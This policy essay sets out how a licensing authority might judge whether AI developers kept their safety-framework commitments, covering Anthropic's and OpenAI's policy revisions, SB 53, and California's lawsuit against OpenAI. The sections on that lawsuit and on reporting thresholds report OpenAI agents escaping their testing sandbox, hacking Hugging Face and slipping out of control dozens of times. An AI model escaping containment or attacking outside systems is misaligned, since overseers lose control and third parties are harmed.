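
A less noticed change took effect on 31 March 2025. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to define the next level of danger, and the tests for it, before training a model at the current level, so the company would know what to look for in advance. The changelog for version 2.1 records that Anthropic decided "not to maintain" this commitment, because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

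Anthropic kept part of its original promise in version 2.1, which added a higher threshold for weapons development and another for AI research. But the summary of that version on its website mentions the new commitment and omits the one it replaced. Less than two months later, the company released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and it had presumably begun training that model before the policy changed. An official should therefore check whether the original promise had already fallen due. If it had, Anthropic might have breached the promise as well as revised it.

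### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also said that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

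OpenAI's clause resembles the footnote that Anthropic had added six months earlier, but OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic could also act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy goes further than either. OpenAI's clause starts from strong safeguards, which OpenAI may relax in response to a rival's behaviour. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds the strongest safeguards if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

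OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards, it relied on its own reading of the framework, not on a rival's actions. The new version of the framework that OpenAI was preparing in August could keep, change or remove the clause.

Adding the clause was itself a revision, and it weakened the framework even if OpenAI never uses it. A promise to keep safeguards regardless of competition is most valuable when competition is fierce, which is when this clause would apply. Still, an official can check whether OpenAI has met the clause's conditions. If OpenAI lowered its requirements because of a rival and told nobody, it would be breaking the framework.

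### What the July 2026 index found

Reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated their pause commitments. According to Axios, they called the changes "moving the goalposts" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents, though five of the companies also answered a survey.

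The finding identifies four developers whose old and new texts an authority should still compare, because "weakened or eliminated" could describe anything from a new exception to a deleted promise. In December 2025, METR found that all four companies' frameworks still contained conditions for halting both development and deployment, so any complete removal must have happened in the following seven months. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in that period, but some of the other changes may have been milder. The institute has long argued for stronger action against AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so an official should also hear from the companies before describing the changes the same way.

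Anthropic still came first in the index, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, which is not among the four companies that retreated from their pledges, received a failing grade. Retreating from a pledge therefore does not show that a company is among the least careful.

### Scoring a revision

An official could handle each change to a commitment in the same way:

1. Establish when the new text took effect. Judge everything the developer did before then by the old text, using the ordinary test for a breach.
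2. Write down what the old text would have required that the new one doesn't. If there is nothing, record the revision and stop.
3. Give a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of the four aggravating circumstances, where 0 means absent, 1 means partly present or uncertain, and 2 means clearly present.
4. Send the scores to the developer, consider its reply and any new documents, and then decide how much weight the revision deserves in view of what was at stake.

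The official should not add the scores together, because a poorly timed change to a footnote could then count for as much as the loss of a company's central promise. Changes that strengthen a policy and changes that weaken it also need separate entries. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions between April and July 2026. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. That change strengthened the policy, so its assessment would stop at the second step.

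Provisional scores for the main changes at the two developers might look like this:

| Revision | Close to binding | Silent | Nothing in its place | Encouraged reliance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: drops the promise to define the next danger level in advance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Moderate; check for an earlier breach |
| Anthropic, May 2025: excludes more insiders from its security standard | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Small, unless it could not have met the old wording |
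| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its general promise to pause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Considerable |
| OpenAI, April 2025: allows adjustments if a rival is careless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Small, unless OpenAI uses it |

Anthropic's score for silence in February 2026 reflects removals that its rewritten policy does not explain. Williams and Freund noticed that the new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had previously kept under assessment. Anthropic might object that it published a long explanation and never hid the loss of the pause, but the score is not based on that change. An adequate explanation of the removals could bring the score down to 0.

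OpenAI gets a 1 for timing because it added its clause about three months before it first treated a model as High in any area (biology). Its 0 for reliance is the least certain score in the table. It means only that OpenAI does not seem to have advertised its earlier framework as independent of what rivals did, but a search of its statements to legislators might show otherwise.

The pause commitment deserves the most weight because it was the central promise of Anthropic's policy and the company had used it to win trust. But Anthropic announced the change, explained it and kept its existing safeguards, so the revision is poor evidence of dishonesty. It is better evidence of how long Anthropic will keep a burdensome promise that its rivals have not made. An authority that wants Anthropic to be able to stop training would be wise to require this in the licence.

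## Using the laws that now bind developers to their frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The statute sets no danger thresholds and lets each company write its own rules. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models.

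SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it runs internally. The law doesn't specify how strict the approach must be. A company with high thresholds and weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately and doing what the framework says.

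The words "comply with" make a voluntary framework legally binding. A company that departs from its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which alleged a departure of this kind over GPT-5.3-Codex, can publish its case but can't take it to court under SB 53. The fine is small for companies of this size, and a court's finding of a violation would probably hurt a licence applicant more.

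SB 53 separately forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether the company is following its framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models. This rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company can violate it through an honest mistake. A finding that a company misled people about its compliance would therefore be much stronger evidence about its integrity than a finding that it missed one of its own requirements.

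Developers can still change their frameworks. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. That makes many silent withdrawals unlawful, but the company may still weaken a promise as much as it likes if it gives a reason, and the law doesn't require a good one. During those 30 days, staff may also be following a text that nobody outside the company has seen. An authority should ask the company when it adopted the new text as well as when it published it, and hold the company to the old text until the new one is published, because outsiders could rely only on what they could read.

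### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model but is tougher. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the state will need a reliable record of past violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department already judges the character and fitness of some lenders it licenses, so it may be more comfortable than most agencies with considering a company's past conduct.

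Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Under SB 53, by contrast, evidence that a company has broken its framework has to come from the company's own documents, a whistleblower or an investigation by the attorney general. A regular audit gives someone outside the company a reason to check whether it is following its framework before anything has gone wrong.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company can show that it does so by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Signatories write a safety and security framework, follow it, and log how and why each version changed. They must give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. The public may see only a summary, so an American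 licensing authority would probably have to request the full version from the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to meet the Act's requirements by some other route. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far more serious threat than California's penalties.

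The United States has no comparable federal duty. The FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits, is still a bill. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that legislators were still debating in mid-November whether developers of the most powerful models should have to submit them for independent security audits. A security audit would provide some information about the model, but would not necessarily show whether the developer had kept its promises. To test fitness, the auditor would also have to compare the developer's conduct with its framework.

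### What California alleges against OpenAI

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The claim under that law mainly concerns OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. Under the nuisance claim, the state argues that the testing endangered many people and that the possible harm outweighs the testing's social value.

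The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies but doesn't say which ones. They might include the published Preparedness Framework, or only security rules the public has never seen. Either way, the state uses the alleged failure to support its argument that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. It doesn't need to prove a breach of the framework to win. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can find a statement fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, without deciding what the framework required.

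Bonta may have had practical reasons for choosing the older laws. They let him ask for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and for any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the fines could be modest. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. Counting the people misled instead would produce a much larger figure. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases come from OpenAI's own reports and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

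Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If a court found this to be true, it would show how OpenAI treats a regulator that already has power over it, which may matter more to a licensing authority than a missed public target.

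OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An official could check the briefings fairly easily, because both sides should have notes of what OpenAI disclosed.

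Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop Grok. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the same statute and describes incidents at more than one developer, so a judgment could give an authority findings about several applicants. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, and the court could dismiss the case on that ground without examining how any developer behaved.

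### What each kind of record can prove

These laws will give a licensing authority much better evidence than archived web pages and news reports. Under SB 53, a company that redacts its framework must keep the full version for five years, and the state may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies. An official still has to consider carefully what each document establishes.

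| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated framework, with the reasons for changes | What the company promised, and from when | Whether the company did it |
| Incident report to a regulator | What the company says happened, and when it says it found out | Who was at fault |
| Audit report | Whether the company followed the procedures that the auditor checked | Everything outside the auditor's scope and dates |
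| Complaint by a state | What the state thinks it can prove, and which documents to ask for | Whether the allegations are true |
| Settlement without admission | What the company agreed to do next | Whether it did what the state alleged |
| Judgment that a company broke its framework | The departure and its date | Whether it was deliberate |
| Judgment that a company misled the public about its framework | A false or misleading statement without a reasonable, good-faith basis | Which managers knew |

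How informative an audit report is depends on what the auditor did. Suppose a company's framework promises a new risk evaluation before it releases each major update. One auditor might confirm that the company has a written procedure for this. Another might take ten updates from the past year, ask for the dated evaluations and discover that three came after release. Both could truthfully call their work an audit of the framework, but only the second audit would show an authority whether the company kept its promise. The authority should read the auditor's scope and methods before the conclusion.

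Auditors are also "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing, according to CalMatters. This makes a clean report from an auditor whom the developer chose and paid somewhat weaker evidence, and a critical report from the same auditor rather stronger. An auditor is still not a court, so a developer should be able to respond to a critical report before an authority counts it as a breach.

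Settlements are harder to use because companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones, since a trial is expensive and exposes their documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the evidence-gathering stage of the California suit could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial. If they do settle, the public might get a payment, a list of new safeguards and a statement that OpenAI admits nothing.

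An authority considering such a settlement could ask the applicant for the documents behind the case and decide the facts at its own hearing. Counting the settlement as proof of misconduct would be unfair to OpenAI, while ignoring it entirely would let companies pay to keep their records clean. The authority could also check whether the company has kept the settlement's terms. Breaking them would be far worse than breaking a promise made in a blog post, since the company would have accepted them in writing to end a lawsuit. State lawyers could make the authority's review easier by refusing to settle without an agreed statement of facts, even if the company still denies that those facts amount to a violation.

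It would be impractical to wait for a judgment in every case, as the FCC does for most misconduct outside its field. No court appears to have decided a contested case about an AI developer's framework yet, and appeals in the first one could take years.

### Conduct that falls outside the laws

SB 53 doesn't apply to anything a developer did before 2026, so it doesn't cover xAI's late framework, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, Google's late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the early history of OpenAI's pledge of computing power. Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think, both from February 2026, are recent enough for a court to judge under the statute. An authority that relied only on legal findings would therefore start with almost no evidence from the years when developers made most of their promises.

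Many current promises also fall outside the law, because SB 53 only requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so removing it in February 2026 may not have affected Anthropic's legal duties. A critic could argue, however, that the two documents should count as one framework because they come from the same company and cover the same risks. An official should ask every applicant which document it regards as binding under state law, and since when.

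OpenAI made another promise of this kind on 16 September 2026, when it published a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour by its models. It said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. If OpenAI later keeps quiet about an incident, it may break that promise without breaking SB 53. A court might still find a violation if OpenAI never meant to keep the promise or falsely claimed to be keeping it, because the law's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to what the framework contains. But a sincere promise that a company later breaks isn't necessarily a false statement.

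Reporting thresholds leave out even more. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers have to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. According to CalMatters, state law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage from a single event. The EU's Code has a lower threshold. Signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, but those reports go to the AI Office rather than the public.

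An incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still involve a breach of the framework, since the framework has to cover the risks of using models internally. A company that promised constant monitoring of its agents and then didn't monitor them would have violated SB 53 even if the agents did no harm, but the attorney general might never hear about it. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and noted that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't prove that their models never had. A company that has reported no incidents may simply have had none that met the reporting threshold.

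### California's proposal for state standards

Two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would close some of these gaps. He had requested them in the autumn from four experts: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. Their main proposal would change the purpose of frameworks by having the state set minimum standards of safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones, and having independent auditors test whether developers met them.

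At present, two companies can both comply fully with SB 53 while one takes far fewer precautions than the other. If the state set minimum precautions, officials could also judge both companies against a standard that neither wrote. The law would still hold each company to anything its framework promised beyond that minimum.

To guard against friendly auditors, the experts also proposed that the state license auditors and have the power to revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that they want California to consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI welcomed the report but observed that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. Those details are probably the most important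 in the scheme for a licensing authority, because they determine how far it can trust a clean audit.

Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident. Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protection that current staff already have, which would help an official find out about broken promises of which there is no public evidence. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but this statement doesn't commit the company to supporting any particular rule.

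None of this is law yet. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to begin work with them in January on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. Even if California acts quickly, auditors will need time to qualify and then a period of conduct to examine, so the first companies could easily apply for a licence before any useful audit is complete.

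## Compiling a record that is fair to every applicant

Until useful audits exist, a licensing authority would have to compile each applicant's record itself, using its list of the applicant's promises and its finding on each one. The record must also allow comparison between developers, since a count of breaches alone means little.

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the fullest published attempt at such a record. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. An official who copied these figures into a licensing file could treat several companies unfairly.

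### How the researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point when the company's own public documents, gathered by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company decides what it publishes and so controls its own score.

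The researchers started with each company's main technical reports, policies and announcements. Then they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, the same question for each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and read the documents it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed only the company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was o1.

Two of the authors scored all 480 combinations independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", but some of it would have happened by luck. Companies earned just over half of the available points, and two coders who handed out points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Measured from there, the real coders got roughly halfway to perfect agreement.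 (In statistical terms, Cohen's kappa is about 0.51, assuming that both awarded points at the same rate.)

The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, while only two points separate OpenAI from Google. The team's discussions probably removed many mistakes, but the order of the leading companies is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, and they refined their criteria as they worked. An authority should settle its criteria by testing them on a few old cases before it scores any applicant. Otherwise a company could reasonably suspect that officials had adjusted a rule to catch it.

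The researchers published a reason for every score, which lets outsiders find mistakes. The text of the study lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero for protecting model weights, but the appendix gives it full marks because it does not seem to build frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, the average for that commitment rises from 17% to 23%, and only ten companies score zero. The overall average also varies. It is 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website, 53% in the full version and 54% in the conference paper's abstract. None of this changes the broad picture, but the difference between 0% and 100% would matter a great deal to Palantir if its licence depended on the score.

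### What a score can hide

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate documentation. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could therefore in principle have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on them.

The problem is worst for model weights, since a company that published exactly how it guards them would be helping thieves. The study argues that companies could still safely reveal more, because at least one company had satisfied each of the security indicators. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but a company's silence doesn't show that its security is poor. The study's most alarming result is therefore one of the least suitable for deciding whether a developer is fit.

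Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it earned no points for red-teaming because it didn't explain what the exercises covered or how it organised them. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The scores don't show whether Salesforce tested its models more or less thoroughly than these three companies.

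Some of the points are as doubtful as the zeros. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Anthropic earned one for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme to do so. Although a company's policy is reasonable evidence that a programme exists, it is poor evidence that the programme works.

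OpenAI received all three points for red-teaming, largely because of its published report on o1. But a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week, as Transformer recounted in 2024. The study excluded press reports, and GPT-4o was not the flagship, so the allegation could not have affected the score even if true. The White House commitment on red-teaming covered every major release within its scope, not just each company's flagship.

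Companies also had different amounts of time to fulfill their commitments. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two months can hardly explain so large a gap, and the researchers suspect that the original signatories were already closer to doing what they promised. Apple had much less time, because it signed in July 2024, only five months before evidence collection ended. For example, it had said that it intended to label AI-generated images but had not yet shown that it was doing so. An authority could judge every company at the same interval after it signed. This would favor Apple in one respect, since it had a year to study the commitments before accepting them.

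Half of the companies received four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because their flagship models produced neither. Cohere scored 43% with those points, but would score 35% without those indicators. A promise that doesn't apply to a company should not count for or against it.

### How far one company can move

Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%, which put it third. If an official removed the three indicators on protecting model weights because outsiders can't check them, Google would lose the one point it had earned on those indicators. Its score would then be 22 out of 27, or 81.5%, and it would tie with Anthropic.

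Two other indicators gave companies points for sharing non-public information about risks with other companies or with governments, which outsiders also can't readily check. Without these indicators, Google scores 21 out of 25 (84%) and ties with OpenAI for first place. The table repeats the calculation for some of Google's rivals, using the study's individual scores.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Without weight security (27) | Also without private information-sharing (25) | Range allowing for secrecy |
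|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 83–87% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 80–83% |
| Google | 76.7% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 77–87% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% | 73–80% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 74.1% | 76.0% | 67–80% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13–30% |

The study includes a second average that weights the eight commitments equally, whether a commitment has two indicators or seven. On that measure, Google gets 72% and drops to fourth, behind Microsoft with 74%. The same judgements of Google's conduct can therefore put it joint first, third or fourth.

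Leaving out the unverifiable indicators favors companies that disclosed nothing. When weight security is excluded, Meta gains more than seven percentage points and catches up with Microsoft, although it may well have protected its weights less carefully.

The range in the last column avoids this by keeping all 30 indicators. The lower figure is the published score, and the higher one adds every point the company missed on the five unverifiable indicators. OpenAI's and Google's ranges overlap, so an official would have no good reason to rank one above the other. Apple stays far behind on any assumption about secrecy, though its late start may explain part of the gap. The range doesn't correct for points a company earned through measures that don't work.

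An authority would do better without an overall percentage, in which a well-funded training course for teachers can offset a missing safety evaluation. It could instead give each promise one of five results: kept, broken, unproven, not applicable or not yet due. In the cases examined earlier, xAI's late framework would count as broken and Google's evaluations of Deep Think as unproven. OpenAI's pledge of computing power runs until July 2027, so an official would have to choose between unproven and not yet due. The authority would then report how many promises fell under each result and how serious it judged each breach to be.

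### A procedure for every applicant

Officials should search the same kinds of documents for every applicant, over equivalent periods. They should look as hard for evidence that a company kept a promise as for evidence that it broke one. If someone complains that one developer's safety report was late, officials should check the dates for every other applicant that made the same promise. They should also keep a log of their searches. Wang and colleagues published their search scripts and the sources they found, and an authority could do the same for its public evidence.

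Two officials would then assess each entry without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, a third would decide and write down why. The authority should publish the rate of agreement for each type of promise. If trained officials regularly disagree about whether companies have kept a certain type of promise, promises of that type are probably too vague to hold against anyone.

#### Confidential evidence

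Many of the unproven entries depend on documents that a company can't safely publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could examine such material. Auditors would interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and divides its computing power. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive items at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, and regulators would sometimes get the full report.

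A licensing authority could use similar arrangements. OpenAI's allocation records, for instance, might show the authority how much computing power the company's safety team received, without the public learning how much the company owns. The published entry would give the result and the type of document it was based on.

Secret evidence is a bigger danger to fairness when it counts against an applicant. The company should see everything the authority relies on, apart from details that would identify a whistleblower. If the company refuses to open its own files, the refusal doesn't show what they contain, so it doesn't settle whether the company kept its promise. But officials should record the refusal, because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and other regulators already consider whether a firm has been open with them.

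#### The developer's reply

Before it finalises an entry, the authority should send the developer a draft. The history of an index of AI companies' transparency suggests that this can make a big difference. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on 100 indicators, using only information they had already made public. The researchers notified the companies before publication, responded to their feedback and invited them to write public replies.

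For the second edition, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Much of the rise came from new information, which companies released on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each earned about half of their points this way. Several companies clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data, so they had not been hiding any such labour when they published nothing about it.

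The comparison is rough because the two editions covered different groups of companies. The index also measures openness, so a company improves its score just by answering. In a record of kept promises, a company's answer is only a claim, and officials would still need the documents to check it.

A draft entry could help clear up a disagreement about OpenAI's White House promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. In 2024 Transformer reported Zach Stein-Perlman's finding that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for expanding the scheme to include model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI page. The terms may have changed, or the two sources may define a problem with a model differently. OpenAI could settle the disagreement by sending the terms that applied on each date.

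Each developer should get the same deadline to reply, perhaps 30 days, and the authority should publish the reply next to the entry, leaving out only genuine secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. A developer could correct the date of a safety report or supply a missing report, but it couldn't get a finding changed from "broken" to "unproven" without new evidence or a better argument. If officials change a draft after hearing from the company, they should record what they changed and why.

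#### Correcting mistakes

The record will still contain some errors. The authority should let anyone report them, and when it corrects an entry, it should publish a dated correction and tell whoever has already relied on the old version. It should also check other entries for the same mistake. For example, if Palantir gets different treatment because it doesn't build frontier models, officials need to check whether the same is true of any other company on the list. An entry that depends on an audit may also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

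### How sure an official needs to be

An authority must also say how strong the evidence has to be before an official records a breach. The natural choice in the United States is the preponderance of the evidence, the more-likely-than-not standard that the FCC judge applied to the radio station in Tennessee. The Supreme Court approved it in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), after the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a fund manager from the investment advice business for violations that included fraud. The manager had argued that the agency needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard.

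If that standard is high enough for banning someone from an industry, it should be high enough for an entry in a file, which by itself takes nothing away from the company. A stricter standard would also benefit developers that keep poor records, since developers hold most of the relevant documents. Officials should still be slow to conclude that managers lied. Confusion and bad planning are more common than deception, so it takes more evidence to make deception the more likely explanation.

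xAI's late framework easily meets this standard. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 probably does too, unless xAI can point to an exception in its policy. The allegation about OpenAI's computing power comes from credible people, but an official who had not seen the allocation records should leave it as unproven. "Kept" should require the same level of proof as "broken". If officials recorded a promise as kept whenever nobody had proved otherwise, the most secretive company would have the best record.

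Under this approach, if a developer faced ten separate allegations, each with a 40% chance of being true, an official would record no breaches. Yet if the allegations are independent, there is more than a 99% chance that at least one is true. The official can't turn that into a finding, because the company would not know which allegation it had to answer. Allegations about one company also often come from the same few critics, so they may not be independent. But ten plausible allegations are a very good reason to demand the company's documents.

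### Who supplies the evidence

Watchdog groups are good at comparing a company's promises with its public documents, and they often notice a change before anyone else. But they can rarely see inside the company. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer that outsiders don't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what they test for. Many watchdogs also campaign for stricter laws, and they choose which companies to investigate. An official can rely on a saved web page no matter who found it, but should check independently whether a promise was as strict as a campaigner believes.

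Journalists can get answers that researchers working only from public documents can't. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original White House signatories how they had carried out each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. But Wang and colleagues point out that the replies were brief, and a company's description of its own conduct needs checking. Reporters may also depend on anonymous sources or have personal connections to the industry. The Transformer article included a disclosure that its writer's partner worked at Google DeepMind. Readers needed to know this, but it doesn't discredit the article, which criticised Google's flaw-reporting scheme as well as those of others.

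A whistleblower may be the only person willing to describe what happened in a meeting or how long a test took. One said that OpenAI had planned the GPT-4o launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI's test logs and calendar could confirm or refute much of that. Even an accurate account might not prove a breach, because the White House commitments set no minimum time for testing. Whistleblowers may also know only their own team's work, bear a grudge, or have joined a competitor. An official should interview them in confidence and use what they say to decide which documents to request.

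Auditors can see far more, though how much they can establish depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit of that kind.

To limit the pressure on auditors to please the companies that pay them, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Its own authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and could gain work from a large auditing market. Academic researchers also have outside ties. The White House study discloses that one of its authors was involved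 in the EU's Code of Practice and that another later worked in government.

### Keeping the record from becoming a pretext

A government could use the record to punish a particular developer without inventing any breaches. Every large developer has missed or changed some commitment, so officials could search the disfavoured company's archives more thoroughly, read its promises more strictly, and publish the results just before an important decision. The record would then be unfair even if every entry were accurate. Officials could also ignore a favoured company's breaches, which is harder to notice because the record would contain no entry for critics to challenge.

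The procedure offers some protection, since officials would have to apply the same searches and criteria to every applicant. The authority could also publish all the applicants' records on the same day, including complaints it closed without finding a breach. Critics could then see whether one company had received unusual attention. Staff should also log any contact from the White House, members of Congress or rival companies about an applicant.

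The people who compile the record should not also decide on the licence. Under Jayapal's proposal, Congress would vote on the charters of the largest developers, and its members are unlikely to ignore politics. They could at least receive a finished record that they could not edit. A separate office within the authority could compile it, with career staff whom the head of the authority cannot dismiss over a finding.

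An outside body is another possibility. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. They propose supervision by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, which would give the body legitimacy but also give a hostile administration a way to pressure it. No arrangement removes this risk completely, so a developer also needs the right to challenge its record in court.

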